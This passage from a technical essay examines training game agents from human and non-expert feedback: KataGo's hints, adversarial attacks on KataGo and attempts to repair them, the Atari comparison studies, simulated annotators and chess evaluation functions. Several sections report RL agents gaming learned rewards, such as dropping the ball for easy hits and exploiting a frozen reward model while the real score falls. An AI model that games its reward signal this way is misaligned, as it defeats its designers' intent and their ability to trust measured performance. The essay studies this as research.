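As with the pawn move to g6, this works only if the agent tries the right move, and the search rarely explores moves to which the policy gives a very low probability. A person can help by giving a *hint*, which marks a move that might be unexpectedly good. The program then always gives that move some of the random noise used for exploration and searches it more deeply. If the search finds that the move is good, the policy learns to play it more often. Otherwise the policy stays roughly the same.

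A wrong hint should therefore do much less harm than a wrong comparison. A reviewer who wrongly prefers the king move to h8 trains a reward model to score that move higher, but if she only suggests it as a hint, the program just wastes some search time. This makes hints attractive for non-experts, although the KataGo work did not test suggestions from players of different strengths. A hint also can't get a good move chosen straight away if the evaluation function misjudges the positions that follow it.

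KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks from 2020 that took 5% to 10% of their starting and hint positions from human games and other outside data. One aim was better play in the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner opening. The release notes say only that the networks are "hopefully" significantly better at it, and don't say whether they also do better in new positions or against other opponents. Measured by games between KataGo networks, some might be slightly weaker than their predecessors, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in self-play. Such games are also a poor test of the correction, because the corrected shapes seldom come up in them.

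### A week on one problem

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. Some early choices in it affect play a hundred moves later. Go programs were almost completely unable to analyze it, so Wu trained KataGo on it for a week with 28 graphics processors, as he described on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street.

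About 70% of the training games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's normal play. A sixth of the games from the problem began at its first move. The others began further along, in lines from human solutions or lines KataGo had come to play. The program never received human judgments about the best move or who was ahead. Wu also adjusted the points White receives for moving second, so that a single point could decide a game.

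In the last few days of the week, KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves people had found in the problem and suggested three new ones. In the best human line, Black won by three points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by one or two with the new moves. Enthusiasts then continued the training for months. The interviewer in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* says that by February 2022 they had a main line of 205 moves that White wins by one point.

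So self-play can repair a severe blind spot when people point out only where it is. But this repair took a week of training for one problem, and Wu left open whether the weakness in large fights that the problem exposes could be fixed more generally or with less training.

Training on corrections alone can also damage other skills. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a network trained exclusively on the small 9×9 board for a few months, including on many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but according to the page, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes.

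### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. In a cyclic attack, the attacker first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties to capture it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website, reports that KataGo still predicts a high chance of winning even many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

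*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program that learned this attack by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Researchers measure KataGo's search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. But the attacker loses to amateurs because it is bad at ordinary Go.

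Amateurs can also see what KataGo gets wrong. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, write that an amateur can find the right defence virtually every time, since the group inside the ring has few liberties and no way to escape. They base this claim on Go analysis, not on an experiment with amateur players. They call an agent *human-robust* if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and, without hindsight, consistently get a substantially better result. None of the Go programs they tested meets this standard.

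Their definition counts only good decisions that people make intentionally. Some beginners rush to capture stones that cannot escape anyway, which usually wastes moves but may happen to stop a cyclic attack. A reviewer with this habit would often judge ring positions correctly, but she would get many ordinary positions wrong. As she improved, she might stop getting the ring positions right.

### The repair and the next attackers

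In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions he had written by hand to resemble the attack. He added other kinds of ring as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repair worked well against the attacker it was based on. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 a new KataGo network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games.

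Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

- KataGo's own method, which starts some games from known ring positions;
- nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other;
- a network with a different architecture, a vision transformer, in place of KataGo's convolutional network.

The table includes the two results from the earlier research team for comparison.

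| Network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
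| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Training each attacker on the repaired KataGo networks took between 6% and 13% of the computing that had gone into the network it beat.

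The *gift attack*, which does not use a ring, leads KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an attacking group that should have been dead survives. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the same shape appears fairly often in normal games, where it is usually harmless, and that the network makes the same predictions under different repetition rules. He describes the weakness as a blind spot of only two or three moves, which is why deeper search fixes it more easily than the cyclic weakness. He also found that older networks misjudged these positions, so the cyclic repair probably did not cause the gift weakness, though it did not fix it either.

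In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and one of the retrained cyclic attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits (over 200 games), and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 processor-days adapting an older attacker to the new network. Training that network had taken about 41,500 processor-days. The adapted attacker built a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. It also beat older KataGo networks, so this weakness most likely existed before the repairs, which missed it.

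These attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked, both in training and while choosing moves, which is an unusual advantage. Even so, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned to use several of the attacks. According to *Positional adversarial training*, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits with a larger ring, after two failed attempts. Another cyclic attack took him more than 20 tries, and the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit.

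### More rounds and a different network

The nine-round defence used far more corrective games than KataGo did. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits, and it kept beating the attackers from previous rounds. A new attacker, trained from an early, non-cyclic starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing, still won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the extra rounds gave some protection. To people, the rings in different rounds differed only subtly and were about equally easy to defend against.

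The defence also seems to have made the agent weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, the KataGo network it started from won 66% of games against the final defender, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Some of this loss may be because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play.

Changing the network's architecture did not remove the cyclic weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested a network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). In 720 games started from positions where a ring had already formed, the original cyclic attacker won 23.9% against the mixed network and 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. The improvement is large, but they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's own repair had looked even better before anyone trained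 a new attacker against it.

### Where KataGo stands in 2026

KataGo has since changed its architecture too. Its training site announced the first transformer networks for the main run in August 2026 and called training "fast and healthy" in September. The highest-rated network is now a transformer. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. They are also weak evidence of robustness, since the networks of 2022 had excellent ratings as well.

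There appears to be no published test of a newly trained attacker against the 2026 networks. The experiments by Tseng and colleagues also did not include the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combinations of details can still make the network fail.

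### Why a repair can stay local

Wu explains the weakness through *eyes*, the small empty areas that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both. Players usually tell a real eye from a false one by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is false. This rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself, where two apparently false eyes may keep the whole group alive. Self-play rarely produces such loops, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups. People also find loops confusing at first, but they can usually apply the idea to new shapes once someone explains it.

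Wu tested this explanation by changing one detail of a position at a time and checking which player the network predicted would own each point at the end of the game. He reports in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the large error appears when a new connection closes the ring, and that merely surrounding another group does not cause it. He stresses that the results don't prove his account of what happens inside the network. He also blamed convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points step by step, but the vision transformer's losses show that this can't be the whole cause.

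Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which an agent's only opponent has the same strength and blind spots. Self-play may contribute, but Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from ring positions. Rings are also rare in human games, so the rarity of the shape may matter more than who played the games.

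Even ring positions in the training data take time to correct. Wu notes in the same thread that KataGo improved first in positions close to the final capture, while earlier positions needed more rounds of training. When the capture is near, the agent's search can reach it and correct the evaluation. The evaluation of a position twenty moves earlier improves only after the evaluations of the positions it leads to have improved. An attacker can therefore look for a ring whose outcome is decided further in advance.

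### What a test of generalisation needs

In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer lists many ways ring positions can vary. The ring can be large or small, and solid or loosely connected. It can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and each group can have a different number of liberties. Distinguishing only three ring sizes, three kinds of eye, three states of the inside group and five liberty counts for each of three groups would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 5³ = 3,375 combinations, and the developer's list is longer.

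Testing on new positions from the same games would overstate how well a repair works, as with DeepChess's validation pairs. The tester should hold back whole types of position from training. For example, the agent could train on rings with small eyes and be tested on rings with large eyes, or train on positions ten moves before the capture and be tested on positions forty moves before it. The test should also include near copies in which the ring has a gap, to check that the agent hasn't learned to treat every large group as endangered.

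In chess, the equivalent would be to correct the agent's mistaken king move to h8 and then test it on traps that catch a different piece on another part of the board. The king move should be the right move in some test positions, because an agent that never plays it again has learned to avoid the move rather than the trap.

People won't think of every type of error, so a new attacker should train against the corrected agent as well. This takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but only if finding attacks takes less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that might help, called MADRID, which searches for situations an agent mishandles and doesn't need to train an attacker.

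### Checking a verdict by playing it out

When a reviewer claims that one move is better than another, a developer can start games after each move, let the agent play both sides, and compare how often each choice wins. The number of games this takes depends mostly on the size of the difference. With win rates near 50%, the observed gap *d* reaches the usual 95% level of significance when the number of games for each move is about

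$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5}{d^2}$$

Separating a win rate of 55% from one of 50% (*d* = 0.05) takes roughly 770 games per move (*n*), or 1,540 for both moves. Even then, random variation would hide a true five-point gap about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many games.

| True gap in win rate | Games per move, 95% level | Games per move to detect the gap 80% of the time |
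|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points | 190 | 390 |
| 5 points | 770 | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 39,200 |

Bad blunders therefore take few games to confirm, but small differences take too many to check routinely. In a week of autumn 2026, 62 volunteers generated 407,608 training games for KataGo, enough to check about 265 verdicts at 1,540 games each. One person making simple comparisons could produce that many verdicts in a few hours. It makes more sense to play out a random sample of verdicts and estimate how often the reviewers are right.

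The games also have to differ. If the agent always plays the same move in the same position, all 770 games will be identical, so the developer has to add some randomness to the agent's moves.

Tactical claims need no statistics if a person or a search can settle them by playing out the line. For other claims, the result of test games depends on which player is used. Suppose a club player correctly claims that KataGo's ring is in danger. If the developer tests this with the uncorrected network on both sides, the copy playing against the ring may never try to capture it, because it also evaluates the ring as safe. The ring's owner then wins most of the games, and the test wrongly rejects the claim. If the cyclic attacker played against the ring instead, the games would support the claim.

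More search can also change the result. One retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536, so a position can look lost at one setting and playable at another. KataGo's 9×9 opening books use far deeper analysis than a normal game, yet the February 2026 update still changed some lines from drawn to won or lost, and others from won or lost to drawn. A developer who checks human verdicts should therefore use several players, including one that attacks the suspected weakness, and record which player and how much search produced each result.

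## How often do non-experts choose the wrong option, and what does it cost the agent?

Checking a reviewer's judgment of a chess or Go move can take hundreds of test games. Checking is easier in Atari games, which award points throughout play, so a program can immediately calculate which of two clips earned more. The best measurements of how often non-experts are wrong therefore come from Atari, although few Atari games have an opponent.

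### The contractors' task

Christiano and colleagues ran the founding experiment on seven Atari games. Their agents started from random play, and contractors supplied 5,500 comparisons for each game. The agents never received the game's points, which the researchers used only to measure how well the agents played after training.

The contractors first played the game for five minutes. They then chose the clip in which "better things happen", judging only what the clips showed. A line of guidance for each game told them what counted as better. In Pong, for example, it was good for the agent to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past its own. The contractors had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. The researchers asked them to answer "can't tell" only when the clips truly confused them.

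Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one game took about five hours of human labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

This task is much easier than reviewing a finished game, because the instructions defined good play and the contractors only had to notice which clip met that definition. The experiment therefore tests whether people with almost no skill can report visible events accurately enough to train an agent. It doesn't test whether they can judge a long-term plan, and none of the agents was already strong.

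Pong is also the only one of the seven games with an opposing player, a paddle that the game controls and that never learns. In the other six, the agent shoots at enemies, breaks blocks, recolours tiles or overtakes cars.

### People against synthetic comparisons

In most of the games, the contractors' comparisons trained an agent about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic comparisons. The results were often similar to those from 40% fewer synthetic comparisons (3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from mistakes, disagreements between contractors, or the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate their answers on a few stages of training.

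Two games stood out. In Q\*bert, where the agent hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its tiles, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game can be confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by people did better than the one trained on the game's score. An agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns the reward for overtaking. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, even when it earned no points, which gave the agent something to learn from earlier.

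*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to nine games, six of them from the first study. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert game tester, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The contractors had no experience with reinforcement learning and again judged only what each clip showed.

| Game | Synthetic comparisons against the game's points (2017) | People against synthetic comparisons (2018) |
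|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close | Better |
| Pong | Equal or close | Clearly worse |
| Q\*bert | Close, but slower | Similar |
| Seaquest | Close, but slower | Similar |
| Enduro | Both struggled | Similar |
| Breakout | Worse | Clearly worse |
| Space Invaders | Worse | Not tested |
| Hero | Not tested | Similar |
| Private Eye | Not tested | Similar |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Not tested | Clearly worse |

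In both studies, the results for human comparisons come from one training run per game, while those for synthetic comparisons average three runs, so small differences between them mean little. The poor result in Pong deserves more attention because Pong is the only game here with an opponent. A small number of synthetic comparisons was enough to teach an agent Pong, but agents trained on human comparisons still improved significantly with more.

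### A mistake rate of 5% to 10%

Ibarz and colleagues observed that their contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of answers, but they don't explain what they counted as a mistake. If they counted every answer that disagreed with the game's points, some of these "mistakes" were deliberate, like the preference for nearly overtaking a car.

To measure how wrong choices affect the agent, researchers added errors to synthetic comparisons. At the rates observed in people, the errors made little difference in most games, but they significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the agent explores rooms and can play for a long time without earning a point, so most pairs of clips are ties.

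Mistakes probably do more harm when points are rare. Suppose only 2% of 6,800 pairs contain a clip that earned points, which makes 136 useful comparisons. If people see a difference that isn't there in 5% of the remaining pairs, they add about 333 meaningless preferences, more than twice the number of useful ones. The same problem arises in competitive games when a reviewer compares ordinary moments from a long game, since most of those pairs don't contain the decision that mattered.

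There is no reason to expect the error rate of 5% to 10% to hold for chess or Go. It applies to people who watched for events such as a lost ball, with written guidance on which events were good. A beginner who compares two quiet chess moves has to predict their consequences.

### Random mistakes and systematic misjudgements

A *random mistake* is a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. A *systematic misjudgement* is a wrong answer that many people of the same playing strength give for the same reason. The two affect a reward model very differently, even at the same overall error rate.

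Take the chess position in which the pawn move deserves a score 1 point higher than the king move. Without errors, 73% of reviewers would choose the pawn move. If a share ε of the answers is reversed, the proportion who choose it becomes

$$P' = (1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1 - P)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model learns a score difference of log(P′ / (1 − P′)).

| Answers reversed | Reviewers who choose the pawn move | Learned difference |
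|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 |
| 5% | 71% | +0.89 |
| 10% | 68% | +0.78 |
| 40% | 55% | +0.19 |
| 60% | 45% | −0.19 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

Random mistakes shrink the pawn move's lead but don't reverse it, because even someone who clicks blindly picks the better move half the time. The model prefers the losing move only when more than half of the answers are reversed, and that takes a mistaken belief that many people share, such as that the king is always safest in the corner.

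If non-experts make random mistakes, the collector needs more comparisons to find the right order. For two options that are nearly equal, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. The factor is 1.2 at an error rate of 5%, 1.6 at 10% and 25 at 40%. In the first Atari study, 5,500 human comparisons were often about as useful as 3,300 synthetic ones, a factor of 1.7. An error rate of 11% would produce roughly that factor, although the contractors' uneven pace may account for part of the difference.

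The two kinds of error can produce the same average error rate. If reviewers reverse 10% of their answers in every type of position, the reward model learns to score the better move 0.78 higher than the worse one in every type. If they instead reverse every answer in one type out of ten and make no errors in the rest, the average is still 10%, but the model learns the wrong order for that whole type.

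A developer who tests both reward models on new answers from the same reviewers would prefer the second. It predicts their choices correctly 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the first, because the reviewers are consistently wrong. The developer can detect the problem only with an outside standard, such as playing on from both moves.

Both Atari studies assumed that 10% of answers are random, which is the same as assuming that 5% are reversed. If 10% are actually reversed, this assumption raises the learned difference from 0.78 to 0.87, closer to the correct value of 1. It doesn't help when most answers are reversed. If 60% are, it changes the difference from −0.19 to −0.21, slightly further from 1.

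A misjudgement can also matter more than its frequency suggests, because training leads the agent to seek any type of position that the reward model overrates.

### Encouragement that trapped the agent

In the Atari work, human feedback produced its worst results in games that require a lot of exploration. The contractors tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this to give people an advantage in these games, but the preferences created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour that led nowhere.

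This can happen because their reward model scores each moment from what is on the screen. If reviewers like clips in which the agent is near a ladder, the model gives a high score to every moment near the ladder, so the agent gets more reward by staying there than by climbing. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem because it gives no reward for standing still, but these agents had no win signal to combine with it.

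In Montezuma's Revenge, the reviewers penalised deaths, which the game's scoring doesn't do, and the agent became passive. Most people would call death bad in almost any game, so additional reviewers would probably have penalised it too.

In Pong and Breakout, the reviewers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. This behavior is especially bad in a competitive game like Pong, where dropping the ball gives the opponent a point.

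The reviewers may have understood both games. A 1.7-second clip often shows a hit but not the point that follows. Hitting the ball was also the first item in the 2017 Breakout guidance's list of good play, so if the later contractors received the same guidance, they were following it. Short clips and simple instructions reduce random mistakes, but they can also lead every reviewer to reward the same intermediate step.

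People who compare board game play may do something similar. Capturing pieces usually helps in chess, and a beginner comparing short stretches of play can see a capture much more easily than any weakness it creates in the player's position.

Even correct answers don't show how much better one option is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as comparing 10 and 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their agent never learned to resurface. They attribute this partly to the comparisons, which didn't show how much more it was worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies, and partly to a change in the training setup that made the penalty for running out of air too small.

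### A reward model that stops learning

To test how reliable a finished reward model was, Ibarz and colleagues took one from a successful run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement, although a finished model should make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. They found behaviour that earned a very high reward from the model but not from the game, so the predicted reward rose while the real score fell sharply.

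These models appear to have learned from synthetic comparisons, which contain no human mistakes. Accurate reviewers alone therefore don't prevent the problem.

When comparisons continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of this kind. The agent's score sometimes dropped for a while as its predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors. New comparisons could then lower the predicted reward for the behaviour that caused the drop. In the runs with people, contractors answered a new batch about every six hours.

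This repair works only if reviewers recognise the exploit. Anyone can see that an agent is walking in circles, but a reviewer of a chess agent might not notice that it has begun to accept a permanently weak pawn structure because the reward model scores active pieces highly. If the reviewers make the same mistake as the reward model, asking them for more comparisons won't correct it.

### How researchers simulate imperfect annotators

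Human comparisons are slow to collect, so researchers usually test new training methods on programs that imitate human errors. The common method comes from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests using simulated robots. Its simulated annotator has access to the true reward for every step and handles a pair of clips as follows.

1. If neither clip earns enough reward, it skips the pair.
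2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses at random, with probabilities that favour the clip with more reward.
4. It reverses its choice with probability ε.

The probability in step 3 is a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t(A)$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in a clip and r_t is the true reward at step *t*. The annotator guesses when β = 0 and almost always picks the clip with the higher total when β is large. A γ below 1 makes the annotator short-sighted, giving more weight to the end of a clip. If γ is 0.9 and a clip has 25 steps, the first step counts 8% as much as the last.

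Lee and colleagues tested one annotator flaw at a time, in two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks. The training methods coped well with skipped pairs and ties. In the hardest walking task, they even did better with an annotator that skipped pairs or declared ties than with one that always named a winner. But they often did badly when the annotator could give wrong answers, including when it reversed 10% of its choices. This result is less reassuring than the one from most Atari games. How many mistakes an agent can tolerate depends on the task and the training method.

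### Why a simulated annotator isn't a beginner

This recipe derives all of the simulated annotator's flaws from the correct reward. When the annotator chooses with some randomness, it is most often wrong about pairs that are nearly equal, where a wrong answer does little harm. With β at 1, it picks the better clip 55% of the time if the totals differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. A real beginner may be wrong mainly about pairs with a large difference, because a move can be disastrous for a reason she can't see.

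The short-sighted annotator comes closer to a systematic misjudgement because it always undervalues the start of a clip, but it still has the exact value of each step. A short-sighted beginner fails to foresee what happens after the clip ends, and this recipe has no setting for that error.

A more realistic test for chess would use a weak player as the annotator. The two-ply search from the chess example would choose the losing king move every time, and no value of ε up to 50% reproduces that behaviour. Lee and colleagues caution that none of the annotator flaws they simulate may exactly match those of real people, and they suggest combining several. A combination would still not include misjudgements of a position's value.

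Later work has sometimes treated programs that make errors as equivalent to human non-experts. *STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) includes experiments on "non-expert annotators" in which every annotator is such a program. With an existing training method, reducing the number of comparisons in one walking task seemed to do more harm than adding errors. This result would support recruiting many beginners over a few experts only if each beginner's errors were unrelated to the others', which the simulation assumes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that how well their programs match human preferences needs further study.

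*RIME* (2024) argues that a method which tolerates wrong answers reduces the need for annotators to know the domain, so ordinary users could supply the comparisons. This is plausible when people who lack knowledge guess, but it fails when they confidently hold the same false belief. Researchers still simulate errors, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the same procedure to test how well its method handles imperfect feedback.

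### Experts and non-experts in a navigation task

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) collected separate comparisons from experts and non-experts for the same task. An agent had to travel between the two farthest of four simulated rooms, and both groups said which of two positions was closer to the goal.

They trained the agent on four sets of answers:

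- 445 comparisons from 66 non-experts recruited online;
- 752 from 29 people on a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics;
- 327 from one non-expert, an acquaintance of the researchers;
- 341 from one expert who knew the project and its algorithm well.

Balsells and colleagues report that the agent learned from non-expert feedback without any loss of performance. They don't give the share of correct answers in each set, so we can't tell how common the errors were.

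This is weak evidence about game agents. Most people can see from a floor plan which position is closer to a goal, so knowledge of robotics gives an expert little advantage. The researchers also screened the online group. Four of the twelve questions in each set had known answers, and 12 of the 78 participants were excluded for not meeting the study's requirements.

The training method also limits the damage from a wrong answer. It uses the comparisons to choose where the agent should explore next, and the agent then learns from the routes it actually travelled. A bad answer mostly sends the agent somewhere unhelpful, much like a poor hint in KataGo's training. The result may be stronger evidence for using non-experts' answers this way than for their accuracy.

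### Measurements since the Atari studies

*Uni-RLHF* (2024) gathered a larger set of human comparisons, with 2,000 crowdsourced for each of five Atari tasks. It compared agents trained on these with agents trained on synthetic comparisons or on the game's own reward. Average scores for three of the games follow.

| Game | Game's own reward | Synthetic comparisons | Crowdsourced comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
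| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |

Boxing, like Pong, has an opponent that the game controls. In Boxing and Enduro, the crowd did about as well as synthetic comparisons, with differences smaller than the variation between training runs. In Breakout the crowd did far better, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had found people clearly worse than synthetic comparisons in the same game. The score of 3.0 in Breakout looks more like a failure of the synthetic comparisons than a success for the crowd, although *Uni-RLHF* suggests that people notice details that a simple sum of rewards misses.

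The training method may also explain part of the contrast. The *Uni-RLHF* agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded play, using an algorithm that discourages actions missing from the recordings, so they had much less chance to discover tricks such as dropping the ball for an easy hit. Non-experts' errors may do less harm when the agent has to stay close to play that people have already seen, though that restriction would also limit how much it could improve.

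Models have begun to replace people as annotators, but they also make errors. *TREND* (2025) reports that up to 40% of the preferences from vision-language models can be wrong in its robot tasks. If 40% were wrong at random, close comparisons would need about 25 times as many answers as they would without errors. *TREND* also notes that these models often have trouble interpreting images and the order of events, which suggests that many of their errors are systematic.

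Recent measurements of how accurately people compare game play are hard to find, and some newer studies report only how often reviewers agree. In *GAMEGO* (2026), six hired experts played pairs of computer-generated games to the end and chose the better one. On average, any two of them agreed 82% to 85% of the time. They were judging the games themselves, not how well an agent played them.

Agreement between reviewers can't be converted into accuracy without an assumption about their errors. If every pair had one right answer and reviewers made errors independently, 82.5% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 10%, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If reviewers shared a misjudgement, they could agree just as often but be wrong much more often.

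## Do weaker players' preferences carry expert strategic judgement?

Chess is a good game for testing whether players of the same strength share misjudgements, because databases hold millions of games with the players' ratings. If beginners misjudge positions in similar ways, an evaluation function trained on beginners' moves should play worse than one trained on club players' moves.

In *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010) tried learning the preferences of players at four levels. They hoped this would produce programs that could give weaker players an even game, and weren't studying human feedback.

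### Four groups of players, four evaluation functions

The experiment used TSCP, a small chess program whose evaluation function is a weighted sum of 332 features. Five of the weights are piece values, and seven cover features such as open files (columns without pawns) and doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file). The rest record how good each square is for a pawn, knight, bishop or king.

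Paulsen and Fürnkranz started with a database of 3.5 million games and selected those in which White's rating was within 25 points of 1000, 1200, 1400 or 1600. They describe players rated 1000 as beginners and those rated 1600 as average club players. They took one position every five moves. The numbers in the table are rounded.

| White's rating | Games | Positions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
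| 1000 | 3,000 | 20,700 | 0.61 million |
| 1200 | 5,500 | 39,200 | 1.19 million |
| 1400 | 10,500 | 75,200 | 2.33 million |
| 1600 | 10,500 | 75,100 | 2.35 million |

Each position had about 29 alternatives to the move played, and the training program assumed that the player preferred her move to all of them. This is a strong assumption for beginners. If a player loses her queen because she overlooked an attack on it, the program still treats her as preferring that move to the ones that would have saved the queen.

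For each move, the program compared the position at the end of the best line its search found, not the board right after the move. A ranking algorithm then fitted a separate set of weights to each group's comparisons. By a cautious estimate, each resulting function got about a third of the comparisons wrong, and the error rate hardly differed between the groups.

### What the functions learned

All four learned functions reward passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and penalise doubled, isolated and backward pawns. Their values for individual squares favour advancing the centre pawns, keeping knights away from the edge, castling early, and bringing the king to the centre in the endgame. Experts teach the same principles, and the moves of players rated 1000 were enough to recover them.

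The functions valued a queen at slightly more than five pawns and a rook at about 3.3, whereas chess books usually count them as nine and five. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guess that an extra queen is worth less among weak players because they often lose it again by blundering. The queen's value rose slightly between the 1400 and 1600 groups, which fits this guess, but the training never used the results of the games.

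The ranking algorithm is another possible explanation. It adjusts the program to score the preferred position higher by a fixed margin, and a bigger lead brings no further benefit. If the program values a queen at five pawns, most lines that lose it for nothing already score well below the alternatives, so training on these comparisons does little to raise the queen's value to nine.

The weights for open files, half-open files and rooks on the seventh rank rose steadily with the players' ratings. These features measure how freely rooks can move and invade, so the trend looks like growing strategic understanding. Paulsen and Fürnkranz point out that it could also mean tactical blunders hide the influence of such features in weaker players' games. All four functions also penalised doubled pawns much more than TSCP's original weights do, and valued knights slightly above bishops, contrary to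 the usual advice.

### The matches

Paulsen and Fürnkranz then played 100 games between each pair of functions at each of three search depths. At two and four plies, they also included TSCP's original function, whose weights its programmer had set by hand. The table shows how many points each function scored against the one trained on players rated 1000.

| Search depth | 1200 function | 1400 function | 1600 function | Hand-set function |
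|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 49.5 | 50.5 | 45 | Not played |
| 2 plies | 59 | 56 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| 4 plies | 68.5 | 58 | 53 | 78 |

A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97 out of 100. The 1600 function's best result was 63.5, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. With only 100 games, the true lead at that depth could be from about 30 to 170 points. At four plies the 1600 function had almost no lead, and at one ply it lost the match, though 516 of the 600 one-ply games were draws, many of them by repetition. Over all three depths it scored 161.5 out of 300, a lead of less than 30 points.

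Only the 1000 function looked consistently weaker than the others. It was also trained on less than a third as many games as the 1400 and 1600 functions, so its weakness may be partly due to having less data rather than to the players' judgement.

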